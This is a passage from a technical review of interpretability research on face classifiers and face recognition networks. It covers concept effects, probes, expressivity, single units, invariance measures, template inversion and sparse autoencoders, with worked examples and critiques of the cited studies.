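CaCE = E[*f*(image) | do(concept present)] − E[*f*(image) | do(concept absent)]

Here E is the average, and "do" means setting the concept while leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from comparing photographs that happen to have the concept with photographs that don't, because those may differ in many other ways.

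Their simplest test used pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. Of the horizontal bars, 90% were red, compared with 10% of the vertical ones. The researchers could recolour each bar exactly, and this did not change the network's predictions. The true effect of colour was therefore zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0. With a stronger bias (99% and 1%), colour had an effect of 0.58, and the TCAV score was again 1.0.

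Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation made the TCAV score misleading, which could happen if the "red" CAV also represented "horizontal". Alternatively, the score of 1.0 could be correct but unimportant, because when a network is very confident, its logit can change without visibly changing the probability.

Hair colour in a photograph is harder to change cleanly than the colour of a bar, so for faces the researchers trained a generator that receives the concept label as a separate input. It can produce two faces from the same code, one with the label "blond" and one without. They trained gender classifiers on versions of CelebA with different shares of blond women and men. As a reference, they also edited the test photographs with StarGAN, an existing generator known for changing hair colour realistically.

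| Blond women | Blond men | Effect of blond hair, StarGAN | Effect, their generator | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.755 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.953 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.978 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 1.000 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 1.000 |

The two generators give roughly similar results, while TCAV scores are high throughout. Goyal and colleagues say that TCAV overestimates the concept's importance, which is a little unfair because the score doesn't measure the size of an effect. But reading it that way would be badly misleading here, since the effect rises from 0.176 to 0.468 between the second and third rows and the score hardly changes.

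A version of the method also works on single photographs. One gender classifier, trained on data in which 95% of women and 5% of men wore glasses, gave a woman with glasses an 88% probability of being a woman. When the generator removed the glasses, the probability fell to 40%. For a classifier trained with a 60–40 split, removing the glasses from another picture lowered the probability only from 94% to 92%.

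### Finding the attributes that flip a classifier

In both of these studies, the researchers chose the attributes to test, whereas StylEx, introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), discovers them. It trains an encoder, which turns a real photograph into a code, together with a generator, which rebuilds the photograph from that code. Training penalises the generator when the classifier under study gives the rebuilt face a different output from the original, which pushes the generator to preserve details that matter to the classifier.

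StylEx then searches the generator's internal style settings, each of which tends to control one visible property. It changes each setting in turn on a set of faces, measures the effect on the classifier's output, and keeps the setting with the largest average effect. Next it sets aside the faces where the effect was large and repeats the search on the rest. This produces a short list of attributes that affect the classifier's output on different faces.

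The paper tested classifiers of perceived age and perceived gender, both at least 95% accurate. Changing up to ten attributes flipped the age classifier's decision for 93.9% of 1,000 pictures and the gender classifier's for 83.2%. An earlier method of choosing the attributes flipped 16.9% and 14.3%. Training the generator with the classifier made little difference for faces, since the same search with an ordinary generator flipped 93.0% and 82.7%.

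Some of the flips behind these high rates may be correct, because ten changes to a face can add up to a face that people would also judge to be older or of another gender. Single changes are more informative. When participants described the change with the largest effect on the age classifier, all of them used the word "glasses". Glasses don't make anyone older, so the classifier appears to rely on a correlation between glasses and age.

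Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, searched for attributes that nobody had thought of. Their method looks for the direction in the generator's space along which the classifier's output varies most. It generates a row of faces along a candidate direction and averages the absolute changes in output between neighbours. If the probability of "male" is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 for three faces in a row, the changes are 0.2 and 0.1, and their average is 0.15. Optimisation then adjusts the direction to increase this average.

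Without a constraint, a search on a gender classifier would find gender itself. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty that keeps the direction the search finds at right angles to the gender direction and to those of any attributes the user already knows about. A person then looks at the row of faces and names the property that changes.

For a gender classifier trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 high-quality face pictures, the method found that head pose affected the output. After the researchers excluded age, glasses, pose and smiling, it found effects from lighting and baldness. Some of these effects were small, such as a drop in the probability of "male" from 1.00 to 0.90, which would not change the label. Baldness is a reasonable, if imperfect, clue to gender, so responding to it isn't necessarily a flaw in the classifier.

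The numerical results are weaker than these examples suggest. Nobody knows the true biases of a real classifier, so Li and Xu compared each direction with an estimate of the most biased attribute's direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.17 on FFHQ and 0.06 on CelebA, or angles of about 80 and 87 degrees. An earlier method scored 0.05 and 0.02. At best, researchers can use the search to find attributes worth testing.

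### Is the effect due to the classifier or the generator?

In all four studies, the generator's directions can mix attributes that occur together, so part of a measured effect may come from an attribute that nobody meant to change. In the study by Denton and colleagues, moving along the "heavy makeup" direction sometimes changed the hair or added or removed a beard, even though they had balanced the pictures for the "male" label. Goyal and colleagues also acknowledge that their generator can mix up concepts that occur together.

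Agreement between two generators is only limited reassurance, because both may have learned the same correlations. Correlations also complicate tests on real photographs. In real test pictures, Denton and colleagues' classifier wrongly labelled 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3% of those without. But the people with heavy makeup were mostly women, and the classifier made this mistake more often for women in general (16.5%, compared with 11.9% for men), so the difference may partly reflect gender rather than makeup.

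One response is to have people check the edits. Denton and colleagues propose asking raters whether each edit changed anything besides the intended attribute, and especially whether it changed the smile. They inspected the pictures themselves but left a study with raters to future work. *Explaining in Style* ran a study in which participants watched animations of the edits and had to match those produced by the same attribute. They were right 98% of the time for the age classifier and 96% for the gender classifier. This shows that each edit has a consistent, recognisable effect, but it does not rule out side effects, because participants could succeed by noticing the main change, and a classifier may respond to small changes that people overlook.

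Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the generator produces a large measured effect for a concept that must matter and almost none for a meaningless one. On coloured digits, changing the digit itself had an effect of 0.152, against an expected maximum of 0.2, and a random dummy label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check would be a clear warning, but a generator can pass both and still lengthen hair whenever it adds makeup.

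Paired controls address side effects more directly. Suppose adding makeup raises the smile score by 0.08 and also lengthens the hair. The researcher can generate a second pair of faces with the same change in hair but no makeup. If the score rises by 0.05 for that pair, and the two effects add up, makeup accounts for the remaining 0.03. Li and Xu describe a related approach in a 2020 study by Balakrishnan and colleagues. People labelled the attributes of generated faces, and the researchers used the labels to build grids of faces in which each dimension changes one attribute and keeps the others fixed. Such grids can control only for the attributes that people label.

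### Removing a gender direction

If a direction represents gender, removing it should reduce gender bias. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tested this on CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches pictures with text. CLIP is not a face network, but they used pictures from CelebA to study the link between gender and hair colour.

They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on CLIP's image embeddings and selected the latents whose values differed most between pictures of men and women. A weighted sum of the corresponding encoder weights gave a gender direction *v*. They then removed this direction from each embedding *x*:

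*x*′ = *x* − ((*x* · *v*) / (*v* · *v*)) *v*

If *x* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The operation also removes part of anything that overlaps with *v*, so if hair colour lay along (1, 1), only its second component would remain.

To measure bias, the researchers compared the shares of men and women among retrieved pictures with their shares in the whole collection. They also measured how well hair colour could still be identified from the embeddings, using the AUROC (where 0.5 is no better than guessing) for the worst-performing group, such as blond women.

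| Change to the embeddings | Gender imbalance | Worst-group AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Switching off the selected latents | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Removing the direction | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Removing an adjusted direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Removing the direction cut the imbalance by about 70% but made hair colour much harder to identify, which suggests the direction also carried information about hair. Switching off the latents, the more usual way to use an SAE, almost destroyed hair-colour recognition in the worst group. The adjusted direction, obtained by interpolating between encoder weights, preserved accuracy but cut the imbalance by only 30%.

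Bărbălau and colleagues report that their method improves fairness by a factor of up to 3.2 over conventional use of an SAE. On CelebA, however, the conventional method had an imbalance of 0.260, more than twice that of the unmodified embeddings, so the factor makes the gain look larger than it is. The adjustment works only for attributes with two categories. Earlier work has found that reducing one bias can strengthen another, and the researchers did not address this risk.

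## Which facial attributes can be read from networks trained only on identity?

A face recognition network is trained without labels for glasses, age or gender, yet researchers can read all three from its templates. They mostly use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's activations. A probe's accuracy means little unless we compare it with what a program could score without using the activations. For example, if 2% of the faces in a test set are bald, a program that always answers "not bald" is right 98% of the time.

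### Baselines for a probe

Balanced accuracy removes this problem by giving both answers the same weight:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy on faces with the attribute + accuracy on faces without it) / 2

*Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) averages the accuracy on faces that have an attribute and the accuracy on faces that don't. Always answering "not bald" therefore scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, however rare baldness is. One of the paper's test sets had 47 bald faces and 1,953 others, so always answering "not bald" would have had a plain accuracy of 97.7%.

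Balanced accuracy does not correct for correlations between attributes, such as lipstick and gender, so it helps to report the best score possible when predicting one attribute from another alone. It also helps to run the same probe on raw pixels or an untrained network to see how much identity training contributed.

### Age, sex and head angle from layer to layer

A probe's error is measured in years for age, degrees for head angle and per cent for sex, so errors can't be compared across attributes. To put attributes on a common scale, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, estimated the mutual information between each attribute and a layer's activations, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the attribute. They called this estimate expressivity. They did not use TCAV because it needs counterexamples without the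 concept, and every face has an age.

To compute it, they train a small network *T* that scores pairs of activations and attribute values. Some pairs are real, and others combine one face's activations with another face's value. Training looks for the *T* that maximises

average of *T* over real pairs − ln(average of e^*T* over shuffled pairs)

Suppose half the faces are male and the activations perfectly distinguish male from female faces. *T* can then give 0.69 to every correct pair and a huge negative number to every wrong one. Over the real pairs, *T* averages 0.69. Half of the shuffled pairs are correct by chance, so e^*T* averages (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 over them, and the logarithm of that average is 0. The expressivity is therefore 0.69 − 0 = 0.69, the maximum for an attribute with two equally common values. With eight equally common values, the maximum is 2.08.

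Dhar and colleagues studied two networks with different designs, using pictures of 3,531 people from a test collection called IJB-C. In the early layers, identity had the lowest expressivity, while age, sex and yaw (the angle by which the head turns to the side) had high values. In the final layer, identity and age were high, followed by sex and then yaw. The paper also compares the results for yaw in one network with the errors of a linear probe:

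| Layer | Expressivity of yaw | Error of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier convolutional layer | 1.36 | 11.42° |
| Later convolutional layer | 1.48 | 8.64° |
| Last pooling layer | 1.23 | 11.57° |
| Final layer (the template) | 0.59 | 11.65° |

Expressivity and the linear probe's error put the best and worst layers in the same order, and Dhar and colleagues conclude that the two measures agree. But expressivity falls by half between the last two layers, while the probe's error hardly changes. A simple classifier can evidently still read head angle from the template about as well as from the layer before it. The two convolutional layers are also hard to compare with the others, because the researchers used only 11 of 1,024 channels in one and 42 of 2,048 in the other.

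The expressivity of identity rises sharply in the final layer. But the total information about identity can't rise with depth, since each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Dhar and colleagues accept this and treat expressivity as a measure of how easily a small network can extract an attribute.

They also measured expressivity in the final layer during training. For yaw (head angle), it fell from 1.13 after 25,000 steps to 0.59 after 200,000. For age, it was 1.22 after 50,000 steps, 1.39 after 100,000 and 1.19 after 200,000. Training on identity therefore made yaw much harder to extract but had little overall effect on age.

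Dhar and colleagues give three reasons why age may score too high. Most pictures of each person in IJB-C date from a short period, so age is partly a clue to who the person is. Another network estimated the ages from the same pictures, and the age labels are probably the least accurate. Age also takes many values, which raises its maximum possible score. The researchers nevertheless infer that age matters most for recognising identity. Expressivity measures only what a network encodes, so it cannot show how much the network uses age to recognise people.

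### Attributes in single neurons

Diniz and Schwartz probed six copies of a ResNet-50, trained on VGGFace2 from different random starts, for all 40 CelebA attributes. For each attribute, they compressed a layer's activations, which can number more than 800,000, to eight numbers chosen to predict that attribute, then trained a simple classifier on those numbers. They repeated this with single filters (channels) and single neurons, where a neuron is one channel at one position in the image. They chose which neurons to try by scoring each neuron's contribution to the eight numbers.

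The paper reports that one neuron is enough to predict gender, eyeglasses or a hat with more than 96% accuracy. It doesn't compare these figures with base rates, but CelebA's labels are public, and the last column of this table gives approximate rates.

| Attribute | Best neuron | Best layer | Network trained on attributes | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.2% | about 60% |
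| Eyeglasses | 96.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% | about 94% |
| Wearing hat | 96.3% | 97.5% | 98.9% | about 95% |
| Blurry | 69.8% | 83.4% | 95.2% | about 95% |
| Wearing necklace | 54.7% | 62.7% | 86.2% | about 87% |

The gender result is as strong as it looks. For eyeglasses, 96.1% is only about two points above the score from always answering "no", and a classifier could reach it while missing more than half of the people with glasses. This probably didn't happen, because half of the training pictures showed glasses and half didn't, so training didn't reward a bias towards "no". Balanced accuracy would show whether it did.

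Base rates also affect how to interpret the results for attributes that seem poorly encoded. The network trained on attributes beats the necklace probes by more than 20 points, but it does no better than always answering "no necklace". The probes were trained on equal numbers of both answers, so they couldn't benefit from the rarity of necklaces in the same way. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how well the recognition network encodes necklaces.

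For most attributes, accuracy levelled off early or rose only slightly with depth. Diniz and Schwartz note that shallow layers may have so many activations that a classifier could find almost any simple attribute in them. For pale skin, blur and the position of the mouth, accuracy fell with depth, as we would expect if the network suppresses properties that vary between pictures of the same person.

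In the middle layers, the eight highest-scoring neurons in a layer predicted most attributes about as well as the whole layer did. In the first and last layers, the top eight did much worse. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that neurons in the first layers receive input from too little of the face, and that the last layers spread attribute information over many neurons as they specialise in identity.

Some of the neurons that best indicated eyeglasses were least active when glasses were present. Many visualisation methods show only the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, so a researcher who relies on them could mislabel such a neuron.

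### Counting the attributes in a template

Terhörst and colleagues asked how many attributes the template itself contains. They tested ArcFace and FaceNet, an older face recognition network, on 40 labels from CelebA and 73 from LFW. For each dataset, they trained one classifier to predict all the attributes, with no person in both the training and test sets. To measure the classifier's confidence, they ran it 100 times per template with random parts of it switched off and checked how strong and consistent its predictions were.

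They call an attribute easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeds 90% on all test faces, and predictable if it exceeds 90% only on the half about which the classifier is most confident. Of the 113 labels, 39 were easily predictable, 35 predictable and 39 hardly predictable. These are some of the balanced accuracies on all CelebA test faces:

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
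| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Bald | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Wearing hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Wearing lipstick | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Mouth slightly open | 74.5% | 67.5% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

These figures support the single-neuron results for gender, glasses and hats, since always answering "no" gives no advantage in balanced accuracy. They come from different networks than those of Diniz and Schwartz, so they support the general finding but not the exact numbers.

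The 113 labels cover fewer than 113 distinct attributes, because "male", "eyeglasses" and several others appear in both collections. An attribute also seems to have counted as easily predictable if it scored high with at least one of the two networks. "Asian" in LFW was counted with a score of 95.5% for FaceNet, although ArcFace reached only 66.2%.

Label quality also affects how well a probe can predict an attribute. "Pointy nose" was hardly predictable in CelebA but easily predictable in LFW. LFW's labels come from a classifier that scores each face, and Terhörst and colleagues dropped the labels with unclear scores, 51.7% of the total. The probe therefore only had to reproduce another program's output on clear cases. CelebA's labels come from people, who often disagree about whether a nose is pointy.

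Terhörst and colleagues find it surprising that hairstyles, beards and accessories are easier to read than the shape of the nose or mouth, because recognition should depend on permanent features. Ambiguous labels for nose and mouth shape could explain part of the difference. People can easily agree on who is wearing a hat, so a probe for hats is trained and tested on more reliable labels.

Terhörst and colleagues stress that a low score doesn't show that an attribute is missing from a template. ArcFace's balanced accuracy for "male" was 98.4% on CelebA but 83.9% on LFW. ArcFace templates clearly encode gender, so the lower figure must reflect the test. The researchers attribute it to the smaller amount of training data in LFW.

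### Single units or many

Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, tested a face recognition network on fully controlled images. They rendered laser scans of 70 men's and 70 women's heads from five angles under two kinds of lighting, which gave 1,400 images. Linear classifiers read gender from the network's template with 98.21% accuracy and lighting with 95.21%, where chance was 50% for both. The average error for viewpoint was 6.34 degrees, compared with 17 degrees for always answering "30 degrees".

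A two-dimensional map of the templates had a nested structure. Men and women occupied different regions, each person formed a cluster within a region, each cluster split by lighting, and the pictures within each part were ordered by viewpoint. This shows how a network can separate people almost perfectly and still retain information about the lighting and viewpoint of each picture.

In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) examined where in the template information about identity, gender and viewpoint lies. They used 22,248 ordinary photographs of 3,531 people and a template of 512 units. Differences between people explained 69.1% of the variation in an average unit, while gender explained 0.45% and viewpoint 0.20%. Yet a linear classifier using all 512 units identified gender with 91.1% accuracy, compared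 with 57% for always answering "male".

Units this weak can still classify gender accurately when combined. If gender explains 0.45% of a unit's variation, the averages for men and women differ by about 0.13 standard deviations, and a classifier using only that unit would be right about 53% of the time. If *n* units vary independently, combining them multiplies the difference by √*n*. With 16 units the difference is 0.54 standard deviations, which gives 61% accuracy, and with 512 it is about 3.0, which gives 94%. This is close to the measured 91.1%, and Parde and colleagues found that the units were nearly uncorrelated, which is consistent with the assumption of independence.

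Researchers tested how well gender, viewpoint and identity could be read from random subsets of a network's units. Accuracy for gender declined steadily as the subsets shrank, and viewpoint estimates were no better than chance with 32 units. Identity was much less affected. With 16 units, a same-person pair had a 95% chance of scoring as more similar than a different-person pair, and with only two units the chance was 72%.

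Parde and colleagues conclude that a template's meaning lies in directions through the space of all units. The directions for identity, gender and viewpoint fell in largely different parts of that space, although each unit carried information about all three. This supports methods that work with directions, such as concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders, over methods that label individual units.

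This result seems to contradict the finding that one neuron can predict gender with 96% accuracy, but the two studies examined different parts of the network. Diniz and Schwartz could choose the best neuron from any layer, and they too found that, near the end of the network, using only a few neurons worked much worse than using the whole layer. A middle-layer neuron also covers a particular part of an aligned face, such as the area around the eyes, while a unit in the template isn't tied to any position.

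In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) identified a subset of units selective for identity and report that manipulating the network showed that these units matter for recognition. Parde and colleagues would object to the word "selective", since every unit in their network helped to separate people, and weak responses contributed too.

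### How attributes arrange people and pictures

A probe can predict an attribute from a combination of activations that hardly affects the distances between templates. Leroy and colleagues measured these distances directly, using five networks (FaceNet, AdaFace, SphereFaceR and two versions of ArcFace) and a cleaned part of CelebA with 1,965 people and about 30 pictures of each.

To test eyeglasses, for example, they chose at most one picture per person, half with glasses and half without. They then compared the distances between pictures that matched on glasses with the distances between pictures that did not. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic measures how much the two sets of distances differ. It is the largest gap, over all distances *d*, between the share of one set that is smaller than *d* and the share of the other. If 40% of the matching pairs are closer than 0.95, compared with 30%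 of the others, and no other distance gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.10.

For most attributes, the difference was significant at the 0.001 level. But the *p*-values are probably too small, because the test assumes independent measurements and each picture contributes to many distances. The sizes of the test statistics are more informative, and all were far below the maximum of 1, so no attribute splits the templates into separate clusters as identity does.

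Leroy and colleagues then asked which attributes had the largest effect. For each attribute, they calculated how much it varies between pictures of the same person, using entropy:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of the person's pictures that show the attribute. Someone who smiles in 15 of 30 pictures has an entropy of 1 for smiling. Someone who wears glasses in 3 of 30 has an entropy of 0.47 for glasses, and an attribute that never changes has an entropy of 0. They averaged this over all 1,965 people and compared the ranking of the 40 attributes by entropy with their ranking by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. The Spearman correlation, which is −1 when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, ranged from −0.566 for the larger ArcFace network to −0.656 for AdaFace.

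In all five networks, the attributes that vary least within a person tend to affect distances between people most. The relationship is moderate, and part of it may come from how rare some attributes are. An attribute that appeared at random in 2% of all pictures would have an average entropy of at most 0.14, even though it would not help identify anyone. "Bald" has a low entropy partly because few people are ever bald.

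### The invariance energy

Within one person's pictures, Leroy and colleagues measured whether a network had learned to ignore an attribute. They change the attribute slightly, record the direction in which the template moves, and scale this movement to length 1. They then compare the directions for nearby templates of the same person:

invariance energy = average of (1 − cosine of the angle between two directions)

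The energy is 0 if darkening the hair always moves the template in the same direction, and 1 if the directions are at right angles on average. The idea is that a network suppresses an attribute by making the same change move neighbouring templates in unrelated directions. High energy should therefore mean that the network is close to ignoring the attribute.

The scaling makes the energy independent of how far the template moves. This makes it possible to compare attributes with no common unit, such as hair colour and head angle. But an attribute that moves templates far in inconsistent directions would also have high energy, and one that causes a tiny, consistent shift would have low energy.

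The first test of the measure used a small network that sorted points with six coordinates into three groups. Only two of the coordinates were useful, and across 30 training runs the other four had clearly higher energy.

The experiments on real networks used GAN-Control, an image generator that can vary head angle, age, hair colour, lighting and expression while keeping a synthetic person the same. They also varied brightness, hue and image quality. Across more than 120,000 images of 40 synthetic people, the networks were most invariant to lighting and contrast, and most sensitive to head angle and age. FaceNet had lower energy, meaning less invariance, than ArcFace and AdaFace for every attribute. Attributes also had larger effects on FaceNet's distances between people, so its templates seem to depend more on attributes both between people and between images of the same person.

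The result for head angle does not necessarily contradict the low expressivity of yaw in the final layer, because the two measures capture different things. Expressivity measures how well a small network can work out the angle for any face, while the energy measures whether turning one particular head moves its template in a consistent direction. That direction could be consistent for each person but differ between people.

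To test the energy, Leroy and colleagues fine-tuned ArcFace and AdaFace on 10,000 synthetic people, varying only one attribute at a time, which should teach a network to ignore that attribute. For both networks, the energy for each of the eight attributes was highest in the version fine-tuned with that attribute varying. This is good evidence that the energy tracks learned invariance, but the result may not carry over fully to photographs because the training and test faces came from the same generator.

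### Why identity training keeps attributes

Networks trained only on identity retain stable attributes because these help tell people apart. If half the people in a collection are women, two people chosen at random differ in gender about half the time, while two pictures of one person almost never do. A network that places men and women in different regions therefore separates about half of all pairs of people. If people smile in half their pictures, smiling also differs about half the time between pictures of two people, but it differs about as often between two pictures of the same person, so it doesn't help.

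Glasses and hats lie in between, because people have favourite accessories. Diniz and Schwartz warn that relying on such accessories could harm recognition in surveillance, where people may not be dressed as usual.

Networks trained on identity keep some information about attributes that change between pictures of the same person, because training only requires each person's pictures to be in the right region of the representation space. This fits the nested structure that Hill and colleagues found.

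### From reading an attribute to using it

A probe can detect a difference that barely changes cosine similarity. Suppose two templates of length 1 differ only by 0.1 along a "glasses" direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.995, so the difference has practically no effect on whether they match. If other variation along that direction is much smaller than 0.1, a probe can still tell the two apart every time.

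In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem in research on the inner workings of networks. They cite language models that encode properties of a sentence that their task does not require, and studies in which a probe's accuracy for a property did not track that property's importance to the model's behaviour. They recommend changing or removing the information and checking whether later calculations change as expected. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) report removing enough gender information from ArcFace templates to bring gender prediction close to chance, while most same-person pairs still match.

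With the laser scans, Hill and colleagues could make a small intervention of this kind by relighting or turning a head without changing anything else. Both changes visibly lowered the similarity between pictures of the same person. The network therefore uses lighting and viewpoint when it computes similarity, though identity has a far larger effect. When they morphed the faces towards the average, which weakened the differences between people, pictures of different people began to group by viewpoint and lighting.

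Hu and colleagues add that an intervention can show that something matters without showing what it does. If adding glasses to a photograph lowers the similarity, covering the same pixels with a plain patch instead would help to show why. The patch should lower the similarity about as much as the glasses if the cause is that the eyebrows are hidden, and less if the network responds to the glasses themselves.

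## What concepts have been discovered in face templates?

Researchers look for concepts in templates without choosing them in advance by first finding directions in the space of templates and then naming them. People can't interpret a change to some of a template's 512 numbers just by looking at them, so researchers often use template inversion, in which a separately trained network, the decoder, turns a template back into a picture of a face.

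### Swapping one part of the face

Plesh and colleagues looked for directions that each correspond to a single part of the face. In ordinary photographs the parts vary together, so a direction for noses would also pick up differences in eyes and chins. To avoid this, they used software that finds 68 points on a face, cuts out the eyes, the nose or the lower face, and blends that region into another person's picture. They used 163 photographs. Putting every person's nose on every other person's face gives 163 × 162 = 26,406 pictures.

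The templates of these pictures still differ mostly because the surrounding faces differ. The researchers therefore average the templates for each surrounding face and subtract that average. With two faces, two noses and templates of only two numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Surrounding face | Nose | Template | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Short | (9, 1) | (0, −1) |
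| Anna | Long | (9, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Ben | Short | (2, 4) | (0, −1) |
| Ben | Long | (2, 6) | (0, 1) |

Before the subtraction, the largest differences are between Anna and Ben. Afterwards only the second number varies, so principal component analysis gives (0, 1) as the leading direction for noses.

Plesh and colleagues applied this to three fairly old recognition networks and examined the three leading directions for each region. For the nose, these seemed to represent length, bridge prominence and width. For the eyes, they seemed to represent sunken or shadowed eyes, eyebrow thickness and iris colour. For the lower face, they seemed to represent facial hair, cheekbones and the distance from nose to mouth.

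The researchers find it concerning that facial hair came first in the lower face, because people can change it from week to week. They suggest that this could cause recognition errors and differences in accuracy between demographic groups. However, the order of the directions also depends on the photographs. If beards varied much more than chins among the 163 people, facial hair would come first even in a network with no special sensitivity to it.

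This method gives better evidence than a probe does of what the network uses. Everything outside the region stays the same, so if the template changes, the network must be using something in that region, or possibly the seam where the software blended the two pictures. The names of the directions are less certain, because Plesh and colleagues assigned them by what they call subjective visual analysis of decoded pictures, and all their published examples for these directions start from the same face.

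### What a decoded picture can show

This study used the Deep Face Decoder, which Križaj and Plesh (2024) developed to examine how recognition networks arrange their templates. To view a direction *v*, a researcher takes the template *t* of a photograph, decodes *t* + α*v* for several values of α, and looks at what changes between the images.

A template does not determine every pixel, so the decoder fills in the rest based on the faces in its training data. Suppose a direction encodes only a heavier jaw, but most heavy-jawed people in the training pictures had short hair. The decoder may then shorten the hair as well, and a viewer would conclude that the direction encodes hair. A large step along the direction can also produce a template unlike that of any real photograph, and the decoder was not trained on such templates.

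One useful check is to feed the decoded picture back into the recognition network. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) rebuilt faces from ArcFace templates and show four examples whose similarities to the originals range from 0.655 to 0.722. These values are close to the average of about 0.71 that Leroy and colleagues measured in one network for two photographs of the same person.

A test of a concept direction would check whether the decoded picture's template has moved along that direction. If a researcher moves a template by 0.4 along "beard" and the decoded picture's template has moved by only 0.05, the beard in the picture has little to do with that direction.

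### Directions from labelled photographs

Plesh and colleagues also derived directions from labels, using Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection of images of 337 people with controlled head angles, lighting and expressions. Their centroid method subtracts the average template for a neutral condition from the average for another, such as smiling. This is the same calculation as a pattern CAV. Because the collection varies these conditions deliberately, differences between people should largely cancel.

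In the two networks trained without an angular margin, the resulting directions turned the decoded head with few side effects. In the third, which was trained with ArcFace's method, the head turned less, and the researchers suggest that this network may be more robust to head angle. But each network had its own decoder, so the decoder could also have caused the weaker effect.

They then drew a two-dimensional map of the average templates for five head angles between −30 and 30 degrees. In all three networks, the five points formed a horseshoe. Because this shape is curved, a single direction can't represent the full turn of a head from left to right.

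Their regression method does look for a single direction. It predicts the angle from the template with a weighted sum and treats the weights β as the direction. It worked reasonably well for lighting in one network and head angle in another. In the other four combinations of network and property, the decoded face barely changed, did not turn as intended, or also changed in unrelated ways.

Plesh and colleagues blame the horseshoe for the failures with head angle. There are at least two other possible reasons. The weights form a filter, which can point away from the direction in which the property changes the template. The published step size also looks wrong. To reach a target value *y* from a predicted value *ŷ*, the method computes

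*t*′ = *t* + (*y* − *ŷ*)β

This changes the prediction by (*y* − *ŷ*)‖β‖², which is the intended amount only if β has length 1. If β had length 0.1, an attempt to turn the head by 30 degrees would change the predicted angle by 0.3 degrees. Dividing the step by ‖β‖² would correct this.

### Sparse features, from one person to everyone

Swapping face regions or using labels limits in advance which concepts can be found. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of candidate directions from the templates alone. Rot and Grm (2024) applied this method to face recognition in *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and interpreted the latents by looking for images that strongly activate them.

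In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2026) extended the work to four types of SAE and two networks, AdaFace and SwinFace. Every SAE had 65,536 latents and was trained on templates from Glint360K. Besides the standard and TopK designs, they tried a gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and JumpReLU, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero.

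SwinFace was designed to recognise expressions and estimate age and other attributes as well as identify faces, so the concepts in its templates may not all be by-products of training on identity.

All the SAEs rebuilt the templates almost exactly, but they used between 200 and 301 latents per template for SwinFace and between 342 and 941 for AdaFace. A weighted sum of 512 suitable vectors can rebuild any list of 512 numbers exactly, so using 941 latents doesn't simplify the template. The fit was worse with fewer latents. A TopK SAE limited to 50 latents missed about a quarter of the variation on AdaFace, with an error of 0.22 compared with about 0.91 for an SAE whose latents were all off.

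Rot and colleagues then counted how many pictures activated each latent. Many latents were active for only 10 to 100 of the 17 million pictures, whereas each number in the original templates counts as active for about half of them. These rare latents were usually impossible to interpret unless they corresponded to a single person. It makes sense for an SAE to learn single-person latents. Identity accounts for most of the variation in templates, so a dictionary vector that points at one frequently photographed person reduces the error for all of that person's pictures.

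At the other extreme, some latents were active for more than 10% of the pictures. The researchers found no pattern in the vast majority of those they inspected, even among the pictures that activated each latent most.

They therefore focused on latents active for between 0.001% and 0.1% of the pictures (roughly 170 to 17,000). They sampled 200 of these latents from each SAE and rejected any that responded to only one person. Two examiners independently viewed up to 256 of the pictures that most strongly activated each latent, and counted it as interpretable only if they agreed on its meaning. The paper presents 16 examples, including infants, baseball caps, eyeglasses and bindis, the coloured dots that many Indian women wear on the forehead.

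These examples are a selection. Rot and colleagues say relatively few latents have an obvious meaning, but they don't report what share of the sampled latents did. Several of those that did combine attributes, such as "young male Asians" and "bald white men". These latents may mark regions where similar people's templates lie close together, rather than separate properties that the network adds up.

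### Do people agree on the names?

To check the names, Rot and colleagues showed 89 people the pictures for 11 of the latents and asked what the pictures had in common. For nine of these latents, the table gives the share of respondents whose answers matched the researchers' name. It also gives the number of different people in each latent's top 256 pictures and the number of those pictures that show the most frequent person.

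| Latent | Agreement in survey | Different people | Pictures of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | 98.9% | 132 | 16 |
| Bald white men | 97.7% | 246 | 3 |
| Older men, beards | 97.7% | 65 | 77 |
| Mouth obstructed | 95.5% | 234 | 4 |
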